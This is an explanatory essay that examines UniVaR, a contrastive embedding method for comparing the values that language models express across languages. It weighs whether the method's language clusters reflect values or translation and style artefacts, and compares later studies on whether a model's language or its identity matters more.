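# UniVaR: do language models' value embeddings group by language and culture or by model?

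## How does UniVaR turn a model's answers into a value embedding?

UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) is a method for comparing the values that large language models such as ChatGPT express. It converts a model's answers to questions like whether to put one's own needs before the community's into vectors, lists of numbers that can be compared across models and languages. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, including Samuel Cahyawijaya, Delong Chen and Pascale Fung, released a first version in April 2024. The group presented the published paper, *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025), at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

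The UniVaR researchers wanted to know which values a model has absorbed before anyone deploys it, and whether different models express consistent values within one language or culture. Developers use different methods and annotators to tune their models to human preferences, and they put more effort into some languages than others. A Chinese model may therefore answer differently from an American one, and a single model may answer differently in Chinese and in English.

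### Surveys and embeddings

Social scientists usually measure values by asking many people a fixed list of questions and reducing the answers to a few scores. The World Values Survey has done this since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used some of its questions to map the world's cultures on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and later refined them into 19. Geert Hofstede described national cultures on six dimensions, the best known being individualism versus collectivism.

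Researchers had already given language models such questionnaires. Cahyawijaya and colleagues objected that six, ten or 19 dimensions are too few. They use "values" to mean everything from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Confucian or Islamic moral traditions to Thailand's lèse-majesté law, table manners and the empathy people expect of a health assistant. Two models could score alike on Hofstede's six dimensions and still differ on many of these.

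The objection is fair, but it shows only that a short questionnaire can miss things, and a longer vector may miss them too. A few dimensions have also worked rather well for studying nations. According to the World Values Survey, successive waves have reproduced the map's two dimensions, and countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports, using data from 82 countries, that most societies rank the values in a similar order, even though individuals' priorities differ a good deal. If models resemble societies in this way, UniVaR may have to detect small differences between languages.

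The alternative to a handful of scores is an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of text and is computed by a neural network called an encoder. Ordinary sentence encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, such as "the shop is closed" and "the store has shut". A value embedding should instead place texts close together when they express similar values. An answer about working late and another about caring for elderly parents should be close if both rest on duty. Two answers about working late should be far apart if they weigh duty against private life in opposite ways, even if they share most of their words. Embeddings are harder to interpret than scores because a single number in an embedding has no label such as "individualism", and a reader can interpret it only through distances to other embeddings.

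### From 87 values to a million answers

The group first compiled 87 reference values from the World Values Survey, Schwartz's and Hofstede's work, the Rokeach Value Survey and, according to the paper's appendix, AllSides' media-bias ratings. Many are pairs of opposites, such as harmony versus mastery. The group then had GPT-4 write 50 short scenarios for each value, instructing it to bring out personal and regional variation without naming any country or region. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, rewrote each scenario as a question about whether the speaker should do the thing described.

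The researchers checked these 4,350 questions by hand and removed about 1%, leaving 4,296. Some of the remaining questions require the model to take a position, such as whether it is better to share the credit for a success or take it all. Others are more open-ended, such as one asking how to cope when other people oppose one's wishes, which a model can answer with generic advice without taking much of a position. Mixtral paraphrased every question four times so that the results would not depend on one wording, which brought the total to 21,480.

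NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta (the 3.3-billion-parameter version), translated the questions into 25 languages, and each language model answered in the languages it supports. NLLB-200 then translated every non-English question and answer into English, so the encoder receives only English text. In the paper's example, Llama 2 is asked in English whether it would work overtime to finish a project or delegate to protect its free time, and it chooses to delegate. ChatGLM, asked in Chinese, chooses overtime because the task is part of its responsibility.

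Translating the answers into English is meant to stop the encoder from sorting them by alphabet or vocabulary. How well this works depends on the translator, NLLB-200. On chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human reference, NLLB-200 scores between 55 and 71 from nearly all of these languages into English, but only 34 from Quechua. Even good machine translation leaves traces of the source language, and the group tested for these separately.

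UniVaR uses fifteen models, eight to supply the encoder's training data and seven to test whether the method carries over to models the encoder wasn't trained on.

| Model | Languages | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 (13B) | 12 | training |
| BLOOMZ RLHF (7B) | 8 | training |
| Mixtral Instruct (8x7B) | 5 | training |
| Nous Hermes Mixtral (8x7B) | 5 | training |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 5 | training |
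| SeaLLM (7B) | 4 | training |
| ChatGLM-3 (6B) | 2 | training |
| SOLAR Instruct | 1 | training |
| ChatGPT | 25 | held out |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B) | 16 | held out |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16 | held out |
| Command-R | 10 | held out |
| JAIS Chat (30B) | 2 | held out |
| Yi Chat (34B) | 2 | held out |
| Maral (7B) | 2 | held out |

All fifteen models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations behind the models of late 2026. They are also not all independent of each other, since Nous Hermes Mixtral, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral.

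The table lists 42 combinations of model and language for the eight training models. With 21,480 questions put to each, that makes about 900,000 question-answer pairs, which fits the "about one million" that the paper reports. (Over all fifteen models, the table adds up to 115 combinations, but the paper states 127.) The 42 training combinations cover only 12 languages. Fourteen of the 25 languages, including Korean, Russian, Swahili and Quechua, occur only in the held-out models, so UniVaR's results for them are extrapolated from other languages.

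### What the encoder should keep

Behind the method lies an assumption about what a language model contains. Write $\theta$ for all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that

$$\theta = \phi(\vartheta_{\text{value}}, \vartheta_{\text{other}}),$$

where $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ stands for the factors that decide which values the model expresses, $\vartheta_{\text{other}}$ for everything else (wording, grammar, style, skill at arithmetic), and $\phi$ for some unknown way of combining them. With the inverse of $\phi$ in hand, one could read the values straight off the parameters. Nobody knows that inverse, and companies such as OpenAI do not publish the parameters of ChatGPT anyway.

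The group therefore looks for a substitute, an embedding $Z$ that keeps information about the value factors and drops the rest:

$$\max_Z \; I(\vartheta_{\text{value}}; Z) - H(Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy, roughly the total information that $Z$ carries. An embedding that recorded everything about a model would have a high $I$, as desired, but its $H$ would be too high. The best embedding contains a lot of information about values and as little as possible about anything else.

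This states the aim but not how to achieve it, since $\vartheta_{\text{value}}$ is hidden and we can see only its effects on the answers. An answer to the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, reveals something about values, while an answer to an arithmetic problem reveals almost nothing. No single answer is enough, because even a question as broad as the meaning of life touches only some of the values a person or model might have. The method therefore uses sets of question-answer pairs.

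UniVaR compares these sets two at a time, much as face-recognition systems learn from two photographs of the same person. The light and angle change but the face stays the same, so the network learns to represent the face. In UniVaR, a "view" is a set of question-answer pairs from one model answering in one language, and training draws two views from the same source. The size of a view varies between 1 and a maximum $\lambda$, for which the group tried 1, 5, 20 and 80. At $\lambda = 1$, a view is one question with its answer.

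The same encoder $g$ turns both views, $X_1$ and $X_2$, into the embeddings $Z_{X_1}$ and $Z_{X_2}$. UniVaR starts from Nomic Embed v1, an existing sentence encoder with 137 million parameters that can take in the long texts large views require, and trains it further to maximise $I(Z_{X_1}; Z_{X_2})$, the information the two embeddings share.

This is enough only if the two views share nothing but values. The paper states that they may share more, and writes the surplus as $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \vartheta_{\text{value}})$, the information one view still gives about the other once the values are known. Translation into English removes the script, and mixing questions removes much of the topic. But a model in a given language might also tend to use numbered lists or often end its answers by recommending a professional. Such habits would appear in both views, as values do, and the objective doesn't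 distinguish habits from values.

### Training by contrast

Drawing two views "with the same values" requires deciding what counts as one holder of values. The researchers treated each model-language pair as a separate holder, so ChatGPT in English is one and ChatGPT in Chinese is another. The paper calls this label the "value ID". They based the choice on earlier studies in which models gave different answers in different languages, and in which prompting in a culture's main language tended to bring the answers closer to that culture. They also acknowledged that using a culture's language doesn't guarantee representing the culture. With these labels, UniVaR assumes from the start that a model's values change with the language and that any two models have different values within the same language.

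The training method is contrastive learning, which pulls together examples that carry the same label and pushes apart examples that carry different ones. A batch contains $B$ couples of views, and the InfoNCE loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(Z^{(i)}_{X_1}, Z^{(i)}_{X_2})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\left(\text{sim}(Z^{(i)}_{X_1}, Z^{(j)}_{X_2})/\tau\right)}.$$

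The function $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two embeddings are. The numerator compares one view, the "anchor", with the other view from its own model-language pair. The denominator adds to this the same term for every other second view in the batch. The loss is close to zero when the anchor is far more similar to its own partner than to the other candidates, and it equals $\log B$ when the anchor is equally similar to all of them. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss weights the candidates most similar to the anchor. The mutual information between the views is at least $\log B - \mathcal{L}$, so lowering the loss raises this guaranteed minimum, which serves the aim stated earlier.

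A small example shows what this does to models and languages. The numbers are invented for illustration. Take a view from Mixtral-French as the anchor, in a batch with only two competitors, and let the temperature be 0.1. The anchor's similarity is 0.8 to its own second view, 0.7 to a view from Aya-French and 0.3 to a view from Mixtral-German. Dividing by 0.1 turns these into 8, 7 and 3, and the anchor's share of the loss is

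$$-\log\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^7+e^3} \approx -\log\frac{2981}{2981+1097+20} \approx 0.32.$$

Nearly all of the loss comes from Aya-French. Removing Aya-French from the batch lowers the loss to 0.007, while removing Mixtral-German instead barely changes it, to 0.31. The next training step will therefore mainly separate the two models' French answers and do little to Mixtral's German answers, which are already far away. At a temperature of 1, the loss would be 0.92 and the two competitors would contribute much more evenly.

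Training used batches of 64 pairs of views and went through the data once. It separated Mixtral-French from four other models in French (Aya, BLOOMZ, Nous Hermes and Mistral) and from Mixtral in German, Spanish, Italian and English. The formula treats all eight the same way because it has no term for a shared language or a shared model. Training therefore separates embeddings by both model and language, and it pushes hardest on the model-language pairs that lie closest together.

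This matters for the map UniVaR is best known for, where answers in the same language cluster together whichever model gave them. If the group had labelled the answers by language alone, training would almost certainly have produced such clusters. Since it did not, the clusters must come from some similarity between different models' answers that training did not remove. Shared values would produce such a similarity, and so would shared traces of translation from the same language.

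## What did the experiments find, and do the clusters reflect values?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues devised a test called value identification to see whether the trained encoder could tell one holder of values from another. A classifier receives the embedding of a single question and answer, both in English, and predicts which model-language pair produced the answer. There are 127 pairs in the paper, so random guessing is correct 0.78% of the time.

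The group drew the questions from four sources: the World Values Survey; PVQ-RR, a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory; GLOBE, a survey of culture and leadership; and ValuePrism, a large collection of situations with the values, rights and duties they involve. All fifteen models answered in the languages they support, and the group translated the answers into English the same way as the training data.

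The group used two standard classifiers. Nearest-neighbour classification finds the 50 labelled answers whose embeddings are closest to a new answer's and picks their most common label. Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Linear probe, right pair in top ten |
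|---|---|---|---|
| UniVaR (λ = 5) | 20.37% | 18.67% | 61.70% |
| LaBSE | 4.03% | 11.76% | 47.48% |
| GloVe | 2.27% | 5.45% | 27.72% |
| BERT | 1.78% | 10.57% | 42.20% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.03% | 7.11% | 33.29% |
| Chance | 0.78% | 0.78% | 7.8% |

LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, did best of the seven baselines. UniVaR scores five times as high as LaBSE with a nearest-neighbour classifier but only 1.6 times as high with a linear probe. With ordinary sentence encoders, an answer's nearest neighbours are mostly other answers on the same topic, whichever model wrote them. A linear probe can discount the topic, so it recovers much of the identifying information in LaBSE too. UniVaR also had an advantage because, unlike the baselines, it was trained on this kind of label.

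The score of 20.37% doesn't show whether UniVaR recognises the language, the model or some of each. Suppose an encoder always identified the language of an answer but could not distinguish between models. For a language with $n$ models, it would be right one time in $n$, so the accuracies for that language's $n$ pairs would sum to 1. Across all 25 languages and 127 pairs, its average accuracy would be 25/127, or 19.7%, almost the same as UniVaR's. An encoder that identified only which of the 15 models wrote the answer would reach 15/127, or 11.8%. A table showing which pairs UniVaR confuses with each other would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't include one.

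UniVaR's accuracy varied little with the source of the questions. It scored 21.1% on the World Values Survey and 17.5% on PVQ-RR, which overlap most with the values used in training. On GLOBE and ValuePrism, which overlap less, it scored 21.3% and 21.5%. The researchers infer that UniVaR generalises to unfamiliar values. However, accuracy could also be similar across sources if the encoder relied on some feature of the writing that doesn't depend on which values a question touches.

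### The map

Cahyawijaya and colleagues mapped the embeddings of answers from the value-identification test in two dimensions using UMAP, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts longer distances. Each dot on the map is one question with its answer. Answers in the same language mostly lie together, even when they come from different models, and the researchers conclude that a model's values come largely from the culture of the language.

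The language clusters also form larger groups. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near each other, which the researchers attribute to shared Confucian and Buddhist values. German, French and Spanish form a European group. Indonesian, Malay and Arabic form another, which the researchers link to Islam. English stands apart from the other Western European languages, and the researchers compare this with the Inglehart-Welzel map, where English-speaking countries have their own region. Separate maps for the four question sources show the same pattern.

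The paper bases its claim that language matters more than the model on this picture. It reports no statistic that compares the two, such as how often an answer's nearest neighbours share its language versus its model. I would still trust the language clusters, since UMAP preserves near neighbours fairly well. The relative positions of whole clusters are less reliable, and both the cultural groups and the isolation of English depend on them.

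To show what distance on the map means, the researchers compared pairs of answers to ten questions they chose. One question asks whether to get vaccinated with an experimental product or hold off. In English, ChatGPT replies that it cannot give personal medical advice and refers the user to a health professional. In Chinese, it calls vaccination very important and recommends getting vaccinated as soon as possible if eligible. The researchers describe the contrast as freedom of choice versus social responsibility.

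That description adds a lot that isn't in the answers. The English answer is a standard disclaimer that doesn't mention freedom, and the Chinese answer doesn't mention other people. The Chinese answer also ignores the word "experimental", which NLLB-200 may have dropped when translating the question. Another of the ten cases runs against the usual stereotype. Asked about giving away all one's money, SeaLLM in English praises the sacrifice, while ChatGLM in Chinese advises keeping a safety net. The examples of similar values include ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers to a question about saving Hitler from death. On their poster, Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe a strong correlation between distances in UniVaR and differences in values, but they give no correlation coefficient, and one can't be derived from ten hand-picked cases.

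An experiment with Phi-2, a small model trained on English, comes closer to testing whether the clusters reflect values. The researchers trained it to prefer answers that other models had given in Chinese over answers given in English. During 3,000 training steps, Phi-2's average distance from the English answers on the map rose from 3.5 to 8.3, and its distance from the Chinese answers fell from 9.7 to 5.0. Some of its answers changed in substance. Asked how important it is that friends and family can rely on it, Phi-2 first answered "not very important" but later stressed mutual help. Its style also changed. Late in training, it wrote that laughing at a friend's joke can "promote the promotion of friendship", which reads like a clumsy translation. The training may have moved Phi-2 across the map by changing its values, its phrasing or both.

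### Traces of translation

Translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text, is the most serious rival explanation for the clusters, because NLLB-200 translated every non-English answer. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) showed that these traces can be strong enough to identify the source language. They studied European Parliament speeches that professionals had translated into English. Their classifier used only counts of three-part-of-speech sequences, such as article-adjective-noun, in passages of 1,000 words and punctuation marks. It identified the right source language out of 14 in 76% of cases, against 7% by chance. Clustering the translations by the same grammatical features recovered the Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic language families.

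Machine translation leaves traces as well. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021) tested whether a classifier could identify the source language of English text produced by Google's and Microsoft's translators. There were ten possible answers, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and untranslated English. On texts of 5 to 50 words, the classifier was right 34% of the time for Google and 44% for Microsoft, against 10% by chance. On texts of more than 1,000 words, it was right more than 99% of the time. Translators have improved since, but their output still carries traces. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o tends to judge machine-translated texts better than human-written versions, especially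 in languages with little training data.

So language clusters, with similar languages near each other, could appear on the map even if all the answers expressed the same values. The larger groups are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since they don't follow language families. Chinese, Japanese and Korean belong to three different families, Arabic is unrelated to Indonesian, and German is more closely related to English than to French. Translation quality might still explain the East Asian group, because these three languages are among the five that NLLB-200 translates worst into English, and the translations may have similar flaws. It is harder to see how translation would group Arabic with Indonesian.

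Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested for translationese with EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament speeches and their translations. They trained a classifier to identify the source language of an English sentence from its embedding. Its accuracy was 8.43% with UniVaR and between 12% and 18% with the baselines. The researchers then put the text into the question-and-answer format used to train UniVaR. Each question asked for a paraphrase of one translation, and the answer was another translation. Accuracy with UniVaR rose to 17.12%, above GloVe's 13.75% but below the other baselines, which scored between 20% and 27%. They conclude that UniVaR captures much less translationese than other encoders.

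The comparison with Nomic Embed, UniVaR's starting point, is less reassuring. Training roughly halved accuracy on plain sentences, from 16.36% to 8.43%, but lowered it only from 21.66% to 17.12% in the question-and-answer format, which is the one that matters for the map. The paper gives no chance level, so it is unclear how much of either figure is due to guessing. The test also uses short texts, while many of the models' answers are a paragraph or longer, and Murauer and colleagues found that longer texts reveal much more. EuroParl contains only European languages, so the test provides no evidence about the East Asian or the Indonesian-Malay-Arabic group.

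Aya and JAIS provide some evidence that translationese alone does not explain the language clusters. Both models learned from large amounts of translated text, and their answers vary less between languages than those of other models. If traces left by NLLB-200 alone produced the clusters, Aya's answers should separate as clearly as other models' answers, because they went through the same translator. The researchers interpret the smaller variation as a sign that models trained on translations absorb less of the local culture. But a model that learned French from translated English may instead write French that carries fewer traces when translated back into English. The evidence from JAIS is also thin, since the study covers it only in Arabic and English.

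Translation could also matter, because it may change the question and therefore the model's answer. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a political questionnaire in Spanish and French. Replacing the official translations with machine translations left the differences between languages largely intact, and models' average answers to the two versions correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 in nearly every case. Poor translation of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain all of the differences between languages, at least for languages that translators handle well.

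By the study's design, the English answers are the only ones that were never translated. This alone could set English apart on the map, a problem the paper does not discuss. Rabinovich and colleagues distinguished original from translated English with 97.6% accuracy, using passages of about 2,000 words. The resemblance to the Inglehart-Welzel map may be real, but I would not count it as evidence about values until someone has put the English answers through a comparable round of translation.

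### Habits of style

Language models also have recognisable styles, which show up on questions that have little to do with values. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to ordinary prompts. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. When another model had translated the answers into Chinese, a classifier trained on the translations still reached 91.8%. Even something as trivial as the random seed used in training contributes to these differences, according to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025).

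Newer models have such fingerprints too. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Even after they paraphrased the answers and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, their classifier identified the right model 56% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Some of the signal also carried over between languages. A classifier trained on embeddings of English answers identified which model wrote Chinese answers 40% of the time.

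Such habits could help UniVaR tell models apart, but they would produce clusters by model, and the map has clusters by language. Habits could explain those clusters only if different models shared them within a language, which could happen if the models learned from the same data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Models that learned to chat in Arabic or Indonesian from overlapping datasets might likewise resemble each other in those languages, whatever their values.

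Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested whether UniVaR recognises style rather than values by using questions unrelated to values, such as a request to write a particular search algorithm in Python. The questions came from LIMA, a dataset of general instructions. If UniVaR relied on style, it should do about as well on these. Its accuracy fell from about 20% to 2.6%, while the baselines scored between 2.6% and 6.6%. The researchers take this as clear evidence that the encoder responds to values.

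The large drop rules out some explanations, such as a quirk of wording that a model uses in every answer. But 2.6% is still about three times chance, and LIMA differs from the training data in more than values. UniVaR was trained almost entirely on advice and opinions, and an encoder often does worse on unfamiliar material. Style also varies with the task. Modarres and colleagues identified the source of 95% of arguments and advice but only 36% of rewritten texts, because a model has little freedom when it rewrites someone else's text. It also has little freedom when asked for a standard algorithm. Everyday advice that involves no conflict of values, such as how to remove a stain, would have made a better comparison.

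### Coverage and the training labels

The limitations that Cahyawijaya and colleagues list mostly concern coverage. No list of human values is final, and they studied a limited set of models, languages and questions. Coverage is also uneven. According to the paper's list of models, six languages (Thai, Malay, Tagalog, Haitian, Quechua and Swahili) come from ChatGPT alone. These six therefore cannot show agreement between models, which affects the main result, though the researchers don't mention it. A tight Swahili cluster means only that ChatGPT's Swahili answers resemble each other. The Malay part of the Indonesian-Malay-Arabic group also rests on one model, and Malay and Indonesian are such similar languages that their closeness is weak evidence for the influence of religion.

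UniVaR's training treats each model-language pair as having its own values, so it pushes apart ChatGLM's Chinese and English answers. The distance between one model's answers in two languages is therefore poor evidence that the model's values differ between those languages.

The loss treats language and model alike, but the mix of training data may favour language, because it covers 12 languages and only eight models. By the same arithmetic as before, an encoder that recognised only the language would identify the right training pair 12 times in 42, or 29% of the time, while one that recognised only the model would do so 8 times in 42, or 19%. Language was therefore more useful to learn, and the encoder could have recognised it from translationese. However, the answers of the seven held-out models generally join the same language clusters, so whatever UniVaR recognises in French answers,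 for example, is not peculiar to the models whose French it was trained on.

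## Do other studies also find that language matters more than the model?

UniVaR's map suggests that one model's answers in two languages differ more than two models' answers in the same language. Later studies often confirm that language has an effect, but they give much less support to the idea that it matters more than the model.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reused UniVaR's data most directly. It presents a system intended to make language models more aware of culture, and tests it on value identification. The system scored 23.87% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, against UniVaR's 20.37%, and 23.04% with a linear probe, against 18.67%. The gain is modest given that the system has 33 billion parameters and UniVaR's encoder has 137 million. Shen and colleagues probably copied their scores for UniVaR and the older encoders from the UniVaR paper, since the figures match to the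 last digit. Neither the new system's scores nor UniVaR's show whether the encoder recognises languages or models.

### Studies in which both matter

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden. Each model answered in every language it supported out of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In a new conversation, the model then read its own description and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure. The researchers averaged these ratings over figures with the same political label, such as support for the European Union, which gave 61 scores for each model-language pair. The method starts from open answers, as UniVaR does, but doesn't translate them into English, so translationese in the answers cannot explain its results.

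The main axis, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish lay towards the progressive end, and answers in the other three languages towards the conservative end. A model's origin had a similar effect. The Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the conservative extreme, while Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end. Buyl and colleagues concluded that both language and region of origin matter, but they did not measure which matters more. Results in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, whereas English is separate from the other two on UniVaR's map. This adds to the suspicion that English is separate there because it is the only language that needed no translation.

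*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports how five models answered the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered four times in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's scores changed the most between languages. They were 4.8 points further right and 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English. GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left in French, and Qwen-2.5's scores changed by at most 0.7 points on either scale.

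These shifts reversed 40% to 50% of the rankings between pairs of models when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of the models were almost tied. Their different directions also matter, because clusters by language can form only if a change of language moves different models in roughly the same way. A shift peculiar to GPT-3.5 would move its French answers away from those of the other models.

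*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) again finds that the effect of language depends on the model. The researchers wrote dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, using topics from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Four open models rated in six languages how closely the action that upholds the value matched their own choice. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 out of 100 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. The two Qwen models' scores varied by less than 5 points across Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian.

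If using Chinese led models to express Chinese values, they should score highest in Chinese, but none of the four did. Mistral's result may reflect weak Chinese more than different values, so I would give it little weight. The dilemmas also make agreement easy, since the competing action usually puts short-term or personal gain first, and a polite assistant would tend to reject that in any language.

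*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the effect of the language a model reads from the effect of the language it reasons in, for English and Chinese. Nine models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. The researchers gave the models each dilemma in both languages and told them to reason in one or the other. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of narrators that a model condemned by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma.

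Individual models varied widely around the averages. Baidu's Ernie moved by more than 20 points when its reasoning language changed, while Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than 3. Part of the effect may also come from role-play, because the instructions told models to think like a native speaker, or from brevity, because their Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long. UniVaR changes the question and answer languages together, so it cannot separate their effects. If the pattern holds for its models, its clusters may depend more on the answer's language than on the question's.

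### Studies in which language matters little

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied five American and five Chinese models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model completed a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, in English and in a validated Chinese translation. For each model, the correlation between its ten scores in English and its ten scores in Chinese was between 0.954 and 0.991.

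The models also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offered four actions, each standing for a different value. All ten models chose the values in nearly the same proportions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. These correlations compare only totals, so two models could choose benevolence equally often but on different questions. The researchers ran this part only in English, and the models' questionnaire scores correlated at just 0.32 with their choices. The stable questionnaire scores are therefore weak evidence that a model would give the same advice in Chinese.

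Open-ended answers can also be similar across languages. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and seven models to write the moral of 14 stories, each available in 14 languages. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the morals were. Five of the seven models wrote morals that were more similar across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The other two models, both small, varied more than people, but their morals also matched the human ones less well, so Wu and Piper attributed the variation to poor quality.

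The comparison with people exaggerates the contrast. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those written by two people in the same language were only 0.011 more similar. Most of the human variety therefore comes from differences between individuals, whereas each model is compared only with itself. The main prompts also asked the model to answer as a native speaker from a particular country, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language.

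*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 agreed with 281 statements in English and Chinese. The statements came from the debating website Kialo; one example is that unpaid internships should be banned. The researchers converted the answers into scores from −2 to 2 on Hofstede's six dimensions. Most of the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The exceptions they name are GPT-4.1 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek-R1 on power distance and long-term orientation.

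A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially in a small sample. For example, only 24 statements relate to long-term orientation. Also, no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

### Which difference is larger?

Three of these studies publish average scores for each model in each language, which makes a rough comparison possible. The table shows the average gap between two languages for the same model, and the average gap between two models in the same language. If language matters more than the model, the first gap should be larger.

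| Test | Same model, different languages | Same language, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, five models | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| Political Compass, without GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Chinese social values, four models | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Hofstede dimensions, four models | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The Political Compass figures are averages of its two scales, and the Chinese social values figures cover the four languages with published scores. Each row has its own units, so the two numbers in a row can be compared only with each other.

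With all models included, the model matters more in all three studies, though only slightly for Chinese social values. Two other results support this. In Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated at only 0.70 on average with those of other models, well below the lowest correlation between languages. Li and colleagues found that most models condemned narrators less often than people did, by 2 to 39 percentage points, a spread much wider than the average effect of either language.

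Leaving out GPT-3.5 reverses the result for the Political Compass. The other four models have similar positions overall, but all of them are more libertarian in Spanish and French than in English, as one would expect from UniVaR's map. Leaving out a model after seeing the data is a poor way to establish a finding, but GPT-3.5 is by far the oldest of the five, and newer models may be more alike.

There is some evidence that language matters more than the model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with survey answers from about 95,000 people. The leading proprietary models formed the tightest group, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was again an outlier. If models become more alike, language will matter more by comparison, even if its own effect stays the same.

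### Telling answers apart and measuring how much they differ

The studies also measure different things. UniVaR tests whether answers can be told apart, while a correlation between average scores tests whether a model ranks values in the same order. Answers can be easy to tell apart and still give almost the same ranking.

Suppose a model completes a questionnaire that scores five values from 1 to 6. These numbers are invented.

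| Value | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-direction | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Security | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Achievement | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Power | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The order is identical, and the two columns correlate at 0.998. Now suppose that each score varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the model repeats the questionnaire. The differences between the languages are then 3, 2, 3, 2 and 4 standard deviations. Together they put the two sets of scores

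$$\sqrt{3^2+2^2+3^2+2^2+4^2} \approx 6.5$$

standard deviations apart. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a classifier that sees one completed questionnaire can name the language correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

Embeddings make this easier still because they contain hundreds of numbers. If 400 independent numbers each differ between two languages by only 0.2 standard deviations, the language can be identified correctly 54% of the time from any one of them and 98% of the time from all 400. UniVaR is trained to pick out and enlarge differences of this kind. Its clusters can therefore show that answers differ consistently between languages, but not that the differences are large.

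Correlations have the opposite weakness. They ignore any shift that affects all values equally, and a few values that every model rates very high or very low can keep them close to 1. Li and colleagues' results show what this can hide. The order in which moral considerations influenced a model's judgements stayed much the same across the language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Yet each model changed between 16% and 37% of its verdicts on the dataset where it was less stable. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

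### Format, age and noise

Language can affect open answers more because a model chooses what to mention as well as which side to take, but style can also vary more. The answer format alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The Political Compass produced large shifts with only four fixed responses, while the story morals were open-ended and varied little.

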